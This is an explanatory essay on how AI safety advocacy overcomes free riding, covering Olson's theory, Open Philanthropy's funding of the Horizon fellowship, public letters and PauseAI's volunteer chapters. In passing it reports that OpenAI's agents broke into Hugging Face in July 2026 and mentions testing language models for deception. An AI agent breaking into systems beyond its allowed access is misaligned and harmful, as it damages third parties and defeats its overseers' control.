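# How AI safety advocacy gets organized despite free riding

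## Olson's argument and why AI risk looks like a hard case

AI safety advocacy is organized work to get governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including the danger that powerful systems escape human control. Advocates draft bills, lobby legislators, publish open letters, demonstrate and campaign in elections. This work takes money or time, but people who give neither benefit equally from any safety that results. Social scientists call this the collective action problem. The standard account is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a book mostly about labor unions, farm lobbies and trade associations.

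Olson, an economist, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it. A person can want a goal, agree with everyone else about how to reach it, and still do better by leaving the work to others. Many American political scientists before Olson had assumed that such people would organize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* recounts their view that one could predict policy by listing the groups that cared about an issue and adding up their influence, weighted by size and intensity. David Hume had noticed the problem in the eighteenth century, writing that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they own in common but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the rest. Olson turned this observation into a general theory of which groups organize.

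The theory rests on the idea of a collective good, a benefit that, once anyone provides it, reaches every member of a group, including those who contributed nothing. A collective good for one group need not benefit society as a whole. A tariff, for example, is a collective good for the producers it protects, but it costs their customers money. Free riding means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. Olson's favorite example was the state. Patriotism is about as strong as any political motive, yet all major modern states tax their citizens because none has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions.

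### When one member will pay

Olson writes V_g for the total gain to the group, C for the total cost of the good, and F_i for the fraction of the gain that goes to one member, i. That member has reason to buy the good alone if

F_i > C/V_g

Multiplying both sides by V_g turns the left side into the member's own gain, so the condition is that this gain exceeds the total cost of the good. Olson claims only a presumption that the good will be provided in such cases, since two members who could each afford it may each wait for the other to provide it.

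A member who buys the good stops when the next dollar would bring back less than a dollar in personal benefit. If that member receives a fifth of the group's gain, another dollar at that point would still be worth about five dollars to the group. Small groups therefore tend to get some of the good, but too little. The member with the largest stake buys the most, and the others have no reason to add to it because they already enjoy more than they would have bought for themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of NATO. He conceded that the simple model exaggerates this imbalance, because a member who has already paid heavily feels poorer and becomes less willing to keep paying.

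Olson called a group privileged if at least one member passes the test. He called a group latent if it is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and he held that such a group will not provide itself with a collective good unless something else pushes its members to act. In groups of intermediate size, no member would provide the good alone, but everyone can see who is shirking, so the group may or may not provide it. Larger groups do worse because each member's share of the benefit is smaller, a handful of members are less likely to be able to provide the good together, and the group is harder to organize.

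### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose that 100 million people would each gain $50 from a rule that makes AI safer, and that a campaign certain to secure the rule costs $20 million. The total gain is $5 billion, 250 times the cost, and twenty cents from each person would pay for the campaign. But the ratio of cost to total gain, C/V_g, is 0.004, and each person's share of the gain is one hundred-millionth, which is 400,000 times too small to meet Olson's threshold.

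Suppose also that the campaign's chance of success rises in proportion to its funding. A $20 gift then raises that chance by one in a million, so a selfish donor's expected benefit from giving is a millionth of $50, or $0.00005.

If the group also included one person who valued the rule at $100 million, that person would pay the full $20 million and still come out $80 million ahead. The group of 100 million people would then be a privileged one. A patron (a person, foundation, firm or agency that pays for a group's work without being an ordinary dues-paying member) can do the same from outside.

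Olson allowed, in a footnote, that an enormous benefit could change the result. He had in mind utopian movements, whose members expect a nearly infinite benefit, so that even a minuscule improvement in the odds justifies a sacrifice. Large finite stakes do not have the same effect. If a member values staying alive at $10 million and believes the rule would cut the chance of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point, the rule is worth $100,000 to that person. If a $20 gift raises the odds of getting the rule by one in a million, the member's expected return is ten cents.

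For someone who counts everyone's benefit, however, the $20 buys an expected benefit of $5,000, a millionth of $5 billion. Olson argued that even a completely unselfish member would not rationally contribute, because the contribution would have no perceptible effect on anyone. He compared anyone who gave for unselfish reasons anyway to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail.

This looks like a mistake. A benefit too small for each person to notice can still be large in total when 100 million people receive it. Let w be the value, in dollars, that a donor places on a dollar of benefit to a stranger. A gift of g dollars raises the chance of success by g/C, which is worth w × V_g × g/C to the donor. That exceeds g whenever w exceeds C/V_g. In the example, caring about strangers 0.4 percent as much as about oneself is enough. This is Olson's threshold with w in place of F_i, but unlike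 F_i, w need not shrink as the group grows. If the campaign's cost stays the same, a larger group makes giving more worthwhile to an altruist while leaving an egoist's incentive unchanged.

Olson's argument still holds in part. The $5,000 figure assumes that each dollar moves the odds equally. That assumption can hold even when success depends on reaching a threshold, as in an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every contribution then has the same expected value, because nobody knows beforehand which one will tip the result. But a campaign may be hopeless, or may already have all the money it can use, and small donors would struggle to tell. Olson also expected rational philanthropists to give where they could see an effect on someone, and a donor who is unsure whether a lobbying campaign is moving the odds at all has a decent reason to do that.

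### Coercion, rewards and by-products

Latent groups do sometimes organize, as unions, doctors and farmers did. Olson explained this with selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Compulsory membership is a blunt form of this. Many unions won contracts that made membership a condition of the job, and the Hollywood unions that later bargained over AI come from that tradition. Many state legislatures also required every practicing lawyer to join the state bar association.

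The American Medical Association relied more on rewards. It helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals they needed. In one Michigan survey, 89 percent of doctors received its main journal. University professors got their journals and conferences from learned societies that were separate from their political association, which had 66,645 members at the start of 1965. Olson thought this separation was the most likely reason the professors' association never became nearly as powerful as the doctors'.

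An organization that only lobbies has nothing to withhold from people who don't join. Olson concluded that the big economic lobbies are by-products of organizations that sell members something they want for themselves, or have some other way to make them join. These organizations then spend part of the proceeds on politics.

Olson's most telling case is the American Farm Bureau Federation. Its local bureaus grew up around county agents, government-funded advisers who taught farmers better methods, and farmers who joined normally got the agent's help first. The federation had 466,000 members in 1921. After public criticism, an agreement restricted the help that agents could give the bureaus, and by 1933 membership had dropped to 163,000. Over the same years the federation was helping to pass legislation that farmers liked, so members left while the collective benefit was growing and the private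 one was shrinking. He was almost certain that the restriction explained the decline, though farming was in a slump for much of that time and dues are easy to cut.

Social pressure can also serve as a selective incentive, since friends can shun someone who doesn't contribute and honor someone who does. Olson expected this to work mainly among people who know one another. He thought a large group could use it if it was a federation of small groups.

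### Where Olson limits his claim

Olson built his theory for economic groups, and in his last chapter he said where it was less useful. He called it "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters, and he saw little use for it in explaining religious lobbies. He also suggested that psychology would explain the committed few who keep working for lost causes better than economics would, though he added that the insignificance of such groups fit his theory well enough. AI safety advocacy does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because its supporters act partly for strangers and future generations, but a catastrophe would hit them too.

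The chapter ends with the "forgotten groups," those who "suffer in silence." Olson lists migrant farm workers, white-collar workers, taxpayers, consumers, and the multitudes with an interest in peace, who had no lobby to match the special interests that might on occasion profit from war. Peace is the book's closest example to AI safety because in both cases, averting a disaster benefits everyone at once. Such groups can still be partly organized. Olson cites a National Consumers' League, which a minute fraction of American consumers had joined.

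A critic can object that Olson's theory becomes untestable if it explains altruism by counting purposive incentives, the satisfaction of working for a cause one believes in, as selective incentives. People who give would then be buying satisfaction, people who do not give would be free riding, and no group's behavior could contradict the theory. Olson himself wrote that a modest donor to a big charity might be paying for a feeling of moral worth, but that if all action is rational by definition, the theory is also correct by definition and no evidence can refute it. He therefore declined to use moral motives to explain any of his own cases.

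The objection is fatal to the broadest version of the theory but not to the narrow one, which assumes material self-interest. The narrow version could be refuted by finding a large group that pays for effective lobbying with small voluntary donations, without compulsion, private benefits for members or a rich backer.

Olson's argument still makes testable predictions if we allow for altruism, provided the altruism can be measured separately, like the weight w above. It would be circular to infer altruism from a group's existence and then use it to explain why the group exists. People differ in how much they care about strangers and differ enormously in wealth, so most of the money should come from a few rich and committed givers. Jack Walker later documented this dependence on patrons across American interest groups. Undemanding acts should attract far more people than demanding ones. Olson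 made a similar point about voting and signing petitions, which he thought were so slight a burden that many people ignore it. Total spending should also fall far below what the beneficiaries would jointly be willing to pay. A mass movement that ran for years on heavy sacrifices by ordinary members would count against these predictions.

### Why AI risk looks hard

Safety from an AI catastrophe closely fits the definition of a collective good. If a rule keeps a dangerous system under control, nobody can exclude non-contributors from its protection. Large numbers of people share an interest in such a rule, but each has little self-interested reason to help pay for it. Many of the beneficiaries live abroad, and many are not yet born and so cannot contribute.

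Taxation, the usual cure for free riding, also works less well when some of the beneficiaries are foreign. It can stop citizens from free riding on each other, but it doesn't stop countries from doing so. In a 1971 appendix, Olson observed that a government will tend to ignore benefits that spill over its borders, and so will supply too little of the good that produces them.

The companies that would bear the cost of safety rules have a concentrated interest, because they are few and each has a large stake. Olson attributed the strength of business lobbies to such small numbers. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and a single large firm lobbying on a matter that concerned only itself was a "group of one." By his reasoning, the AI industry, which has put money into elections, should find it far easier to organize than the public does. However,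 the industry's interests are not uniform. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

The public is worried about AI. In a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to do a good job on the subject, so neither party was an obvious choice for people with these concerns.

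Answering a pollster takes almost no effort. The figures also mix several worries, since about as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and they don't show how many respondents had catastrophe in mind. But Olson would not have changed his forecast if every respondent had agreed, because he assumed perfect consensus throughout his argument to show that a large group could have it and still fail to act. On October 5, three days before the poll came out, supporters of AI restrictions held up signs in front of New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. A photo caption in Ortutay and Sanders' story describes them as "a small group of people," although one demonstration is a poor measure of a movement.

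## How patrons paid for AI policy work, and the scrutiny that followed

By 1980 Washington had far more cause-based lobbies than Olson's theory predicted, and the political scientist Jack Walker wanted to know who paid for them. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, reports on a mail survey of 913 American membership groups with an interest in national policy, 564 of which gave usable answers in 1980 and 1981. He classed a group as a citizen group if people of any occupation could join. Outside money had helped start 89 percent of citizen groups, compared with 34 percent of profit-sector groups, whose members worked mostly for profit-making businesses. Patrons also tended to keep giving after a group was founded. In 1980 citizen groups got 43 percent of their revenue from nonmembers' gifts and grants, compared with 3 percent for profit-sector groups.

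Selective incentives, Olson's main explanation for large groups, accounted for little of this. The big exception was the American Association of Retired Persons and its counterpart for retired teachers, whose combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979 because they offered medical insurance, tours and discounts. But only about 15 percent of citizen groups offered insurance, and insurance commissions and services to individuals brought in about 1 percent of citizen groups' revenue. Most citizen groups coped with free riding by finding a few people or institutions willing to pay. Private individuals took the biggest risks. Among groups with individual backers, 42 percent had received start-up money from individuals and no other kind of patron, compared with 13 percent for government backers.

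Business groups were less self-sufficient than the 3 percent suggests. Dues at the US Chamber of Commerce started at $100, but a handful of major corporations paid more than $75,000, and Walker thought such large payments closely resembled patronage. They also fit Olson's prediction that the members with the most at stake will bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

Walker could survey only groups that still existed. If citizen groups without patrons folded sooner, the 89 percent overstates how often citizen groups begin with outside money. That pattern would fit Walker's view that patrons kept groups alive. His view would be weaker if patrons were good at picking groups that would have lasted anyway, and a single survey of surviving groups cannot rule that out.

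Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, surveyed founders instead. They concluded that many public interest groups form at a patron's request, but that most form because an independent entrepreneur decides to start one. Free riding, they argued, is not a problem for most groups at the very beginning, when the founder and a few friends do the work. These findings can be reconciled with Walker's, because a founder can start a group out of conviction and still need someone else's money to hire staff. Founders may also overrate their own role.

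### From a Facebook fortune to congressional offices

AI policy work had a far bigger patron than most of Walker's groups did. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former reporter, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. In *Our Story*, they write that they will keep giving until they have "moved the last dollar out the door." Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was in effect the foundation's outside staff when it began, researching causes and recommending grants.

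Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, explained the early interest in AI as a bet on "a low probability, but a really big outcome" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He also said that philanthropy could fund "public goods before the government is ready to regulate," which is close to Olson's vocabulary.

Most of the money for policy went to organizations other than membership groups. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that started with $55 million and later received another $42 million. It also made grants to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a public statement on extinction risk. Walker's survey left out university research centers and nonmembership nonprofits,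 so his figures would not have included organizations like these. Unlike the groups that Walker's patrons helped, which had trouble collecting dues, most of the organizations Open Philanthropy funded did not need to collect them.

The Horizon fellowship is the clearest case of this money putting expertise inside government. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had led a team at CSET that studied the AI workforce, and had helped with hiring there. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that CSET kept meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and that he knew of few programs to send them to. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for a first class of technology policy fellows. Zwetsloot ran the project within Open Philanthropy because he had no nonprofit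 of his own, then moved it into a separate organization, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellowship began with an entrepreneur's idea, as Nownes and Neeley would expect, and a patron's money, as Walker would expect.

Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. Fellows then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior ones $70,000. Zwetsloot said Horizon kept salaries modest partly to avoid attracting people who would never work for government pay. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to cover such salaries, so an office that could not afford a specialist gets one free. Horizon also helps fellows find permanent jobs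 afterward.

The salary is what Olson called a selective incentive. Fellows get it only if they do the work, so nobody has to be persuaded to lobby for free. They still give up some income, because the pay, according to Zwetsloot, was nowhere near private-sector levels. The patron pays nearly all the other costs.

A few people linked these organizations. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traces several of the connections. Jason Matheny founded CSET, later ran RAND, and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND has also hosted Horizon fellows. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told RAND staff that the institution's analyses had informed new export controls and a White House action due the following week. He was judging his own institution's influence, though he was in a good position to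 know.

### Politico's investigation and the replies

In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes his evidence. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that deal with science and commerce.

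The spending was small by Washington standards. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But Horizon's fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, and he later went to work at Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has since told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress."

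Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get particular policies. He added that some people who have worked at the big AI companies come away quite critical of them.

Neither Politico's evidence, as Lazzaro recounts it, nor the Washington Examiner's includes a case of a fellow shaping a bill to favor an AI company. The closest thing to evidence linking a fellow to a bill concerns Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025, he introduced a bill that would make sellers of the most advanced chips serve American customers before foreign ones. Limits on chip exports to China are popular with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, but less popular with chipmakers. Moskovitz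 has said he belongs to the movement. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow was involved.

The more plausible worry is that the fellowship spreads its patron's outlook, which could happen without any instructions. In Walker's survey, 46 percent of groups that received government money wanted more government intervention, compared with 21 percent of groups that received none. Walker took this as strong circumstantial evidence that agencies seldom sponsor groups that don't share their sympathies, though the money may also have changed some minds. A fellowship that asks for people worried or excited enough about AI to take a pay cut will attract a particular kind of person even if, as Horizon says, it never screens for ideology. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, and some have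 published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The critics in Politico's reporting also feared that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from regulating harms AI was already causing. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked whether Open Philanthropy's outlook biased fellows against work on current harms, Zwetsloot stressed Horizon's independence and said that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. He also mentioned fellows who had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and one who had helped run the government's free COVID test program. These examples suggest that fellows don't work only on extinction risk, but they are less useful for judging what Congress would have discussed without the fellows. Extra staff add to an office's capacity, but committees can hold only a limited number of hearings, so attention to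 long-term dangers could still displace other topics.

Blumenthal's fellow raised a different problem, because Blumenthal sat on a Senate committee that had just unveiled plans for licensing AI. Licenses can protect incumbents, since a start-up faces much the same paperwork as a large company and has fewer lawyers to do it. A licensing rule would then be a collective good for the companies already in business, much like a tariff. The problem is less serious if only developers with enormous computing budgets need a license, because most of the burden then falls on the incumbents.

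In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, revived the accusation against Anthropic directly. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks objected to too much regulation, whereas Politico's sources thought the safety network would help big companies avoid it.

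Open Philanthropy published the fellowship grant and its exact amount on its own website, so Lazzaro's description of it as "covertly" wielding influence is too strong. But the money has become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures. Nearly $18 million came through charities that mostly manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which the charity makes grants in its own name on a donor's recommendation. Outsiders can't tell from the filings who those donors were, or whether Moskovitz and Tuna were among them.

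Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also became less transparent, by its own account. It once published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that this "radical transparency didn't scale well," and that each fund now features its own grants instead of sharing one central database. These choices are understandable for a growing organization, but they came just as the sums were getting much larger.

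### A billion dollars a year

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to show other wealthy donors that they could join. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 with six weeks of the year left.

Its AI grants grew even faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field and training them). The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on aligning AI with human intentions. Coefficient gives no separate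 figure for policy, but it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Money is no longer the main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient's AI staff, told applicants that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough hires millions would go unspent for another year. One commenter was puzzled, naming five organizations that could use another $10 million. The post also describes how staff look for a gap in the field, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new organization get started, whereas Nownes and Neeley found that most founders acted without a patron's prompting.

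Growth on this scale attracted new critics. In 2025 Sacks attacked what he called a "doomer industrial complex." Fortune (2025) reported his complaint alongside the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of AI alarm, who had documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors that included Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. Open Philanthropy rejected the suggestion that it was peddling science-fiction doom.

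Weiss-Blatt's figure of a billion dollars is believable, since Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to more than half of it. But it is a poor measure of lobbying, because much of the money paid for laboratory research, such as testing language models for deception. A later map of hers reached $2.9 billion by adding projected money to money already given, and the projected money cannot have bought any influence yet. Her claim that the funding is concentrated is better supported. A handful of people supplied most of the money, as Olson's reasoning would predict for a cause like this one once some altruism is allowed for.

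The next donors may be the staff of the AI companies. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder). Berger, working from another person's model, told Smith that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could produce about $40 billion a year in new giving. Much of that would go to other causes, such as global health, and donors don't always keep their pledges. Even a twentieth of the $40 billion would be twice what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

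### What dependence on a patron risks

Walker's article presents two student organizations as warnings. The National Student Association almost collapsed in 1967, after news broke that the Central Intelligence Agency had been funding it for years. Students for a Democratic Society grew from 150 activists in 1962 to more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, and it employed over 300 full-time organizers, but its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers. The union stopped paying as the group turned toward revolution, and according to Walker, the staff fell apart almost at once. Factional fighting was already bad by then, so losing the grants may not have been the only cause, but the members' dues were not enough to keep the organization running.

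Exposure threatens Horizon less than it did the student association, because Horizon has no members who might quit in disgust and its patron was never a secret. It does need offices willing to take its fellows, but Banks's office took one well after Politico's investigation. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A scandal that made fellows look like agents of one party or company would do more damage.

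A patron's withdrawal is the more immediate danger for most groups in the field. *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation was leaving a few smaller causes that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. The change was minor for the foundation, but a grantee in one of those causes could lose most of its budget. Patrons can also fail. When Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, nonprofits that were counting on grants from its charitable fund were left short, and some faced demands to return money they had already received.

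A group that fears losing its patron may also soften its demands before the patron objects. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Large funders reject most proposals, so one refusal is weak evidence for Elmore's claim. Her suspicion will be harder to dismiss if Anthropic's staff become major donors, because groups campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI would be asking them to fund work that threatens the value of their own shares.

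Those shares also tie the money to the market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Redwood Research, for instance, helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Berger said that this kind of infrastructure would not exist without philanthropy. If AI stocks crashed, budgets for such work could shrink. Some groups have tried to stay financially independent of the companies. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, does accept money from the large AI companies.

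## Public letters and volunteer groups

For a legislator, signatures and crowds are better evidence of whether voters care about AI than the size of a think tank's budget, because the public has to supply them. Far more people will sign a letter than run a local protest group, because signing takes a minute while running a group can take up evenings and weekends for years.

Signing a public letter takes little effort, and many people disregard effort that small, as Olson noted of petitions. People may sign without expecting to change the outcome, because they enjoy speaking up or appearing on a list with famous scientists. Each respected name also makes the view safer for the next person to hold. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, two leaders of the protest group PauseAI, illustrate this with the choice of a restaurant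 for a date. If dinner disappoints, the person who chose gets blamed for picking an empty restaurant but not a packed, ordinary one. Politicians who privately worry about AI are in much the same position, and a long list of signers means they would not be alone in speaking up.

Signing a public letter takes about a minute, but it is risky for some people. A scientist may seem like a crank, and an employee of an AI company may anger their employer. Their signatures are also the most persuasive, because people with something to lose are less likely to sign lightly.

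### Two appeals in 2023

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published a letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, though FLI's published count later stood at about 33,000.

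Signing took little effort partly because FLI had already written the text and, weeks before publication, personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures. FLI could afford this work because Vitalik Buterin had given it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. A letter with thousands of signatures can therefore depend on a major donor as much as a think tank does.

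In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives had signed it by its release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

None of those three executives had signed FLI's letter, which would have committed them to stopping work. The one-sentence statement did not commit them to any specific action. Someone who believes AI might cause extinction could conclude that everyone should stop building it, or that a careful company should build it first. The statement's breadth attracted the executives, but it also made their signatures weak evidence that they would slow down.

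The two appeals had different effects. No leading lab announced a pause, and Musk unveiled his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The one-sentence statement made the worry respectable but left open what anyone should do about it, so it could not fail as visibly. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech that September, and PauseAI was still citing the executives' signatures in 2026 to argue that its demands were reasonable.

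### Why experts signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two students writing for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of FLI's letter why they signed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer at MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven people contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews.

Almost none of these signers had much hope that the letter would bring about a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line." Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. They shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast and a wish to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter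 gave cautious companies some cover. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, said that regulators would make a difference, not a thousand signatures.

About one in four people responded, so the sample may overrepresent those with mixed feelings to air, and it provides no evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later. Still, the responses show that a signature can mean much less than agreement with the text. They also help explain why these experts signed. As in Olson's latent groups, the forty-thousandth name on a list makes no noticeable difference, but a well-known professor's name among the first few hundred can affect how journalists treat the whole letter. If signers wanted attention rather than a pause, their signatures plausibly helped produce it.

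### Hype, present harms and enforcement

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called FLI's letter misleading and said it ignored real risks in favor of science-fiction ones. They argued in part that such warnings exaggerate what AI can do, which also flatters the companies selling it. The suspicion that the warnings are marketing is somewhat plausible for executives, who could look responsible by signing the extinction statement without giving anything up, but much less so for retired academics with no product to sell. The objection about exaggeration has weakened since 2023, most visibly with the break-in at Hugging Face.

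The charge of neglecting present harms applies more to the letters than to the people who signed them. The signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about misinformation, job losses, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power, and most did not expect an apocalypse. But legislators read the letters, not the interviews, so a letter that puts extinction first can steer attention toward it even if most signers were more worried about other things.

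Enforcement is the hardest problem. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Juvshik pointed out that FLI's proposal had no way to make a lab comply. A company that paused would bear the burden while its rivals kept working and shared in any benefit from safer development. A letter makes it easier for advocates to contribute, but it doesn't reduce the companies' incentive to free ride on each other's restraint. FLI's appeal to governments partly addressed this, since governments can fine companies that don't comply, but Juvshik noted that countries can free ride on each other too.

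### A ban and a slower pace

FLI tried again in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. This was a bigger demand than a six-month pause, yet it drew an even wider range of people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Because the call targeted a technology that did not yet exist, signers avoided the awkwardness of asking anyone to switch off a current product.

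In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They had more to lose than most professors, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares and signing could annoy their employers. Signing together lowers the risk of retaliation, because dismissing hundreds of employees is much harder than dismissing one. They also asked for the means to slow down rather than a ban, a milder request that people who disagree about when to slow down can all support.

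By autumn, leaders of several of these companies were calling for a slowdown. The letter may have encouraged them, but alarming incidents that summer gave them separate reasons to do so.

None of these appeals created an organization that could act again. The organizers had only a mailing list and some press coverage afterward. Signers owe no dues and usually have not met each other, and someone who signed despite disagreeing with half the text has not agreed to a next step.

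### How PauseAI keeps its volunteers

PauseAI is an attempt at something more permanent. Joep Meindertsma started it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about AI. Like most founders in Nownes and Neeley's survey, he began without waiting for a patron. A handful of people came to the group's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep it under control.

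Volunteers first gathered on Discord, a chat platform, and joined weekly calls. Some then started groups in their own countries. The German chapter now has a routine for starting local groups. When a potential leader appears in a city, a full-time volunteer helps plan a first event, travels there and hands out flyers with the local members. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other groups, and the national chapter offers it topics and activities for its meetings. The chapter also tries to make sure the group will survive if its leader leaves. Da Rui and Fournes write that in the early years, some chapters ended because one or two busy volunteers moved away.

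Volunteer groups divide the work into tasks small enough for people with jobs. An online tool lets supporters send a personalized email to a politician in under a minute. In Britain, volunteers can pick tasks from a website according to their skills and free time. People who want to do more can attend training conferences called PauseCons. The one in Brussels in February 2026 drew about eighty people from fifteen countries, and some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks.

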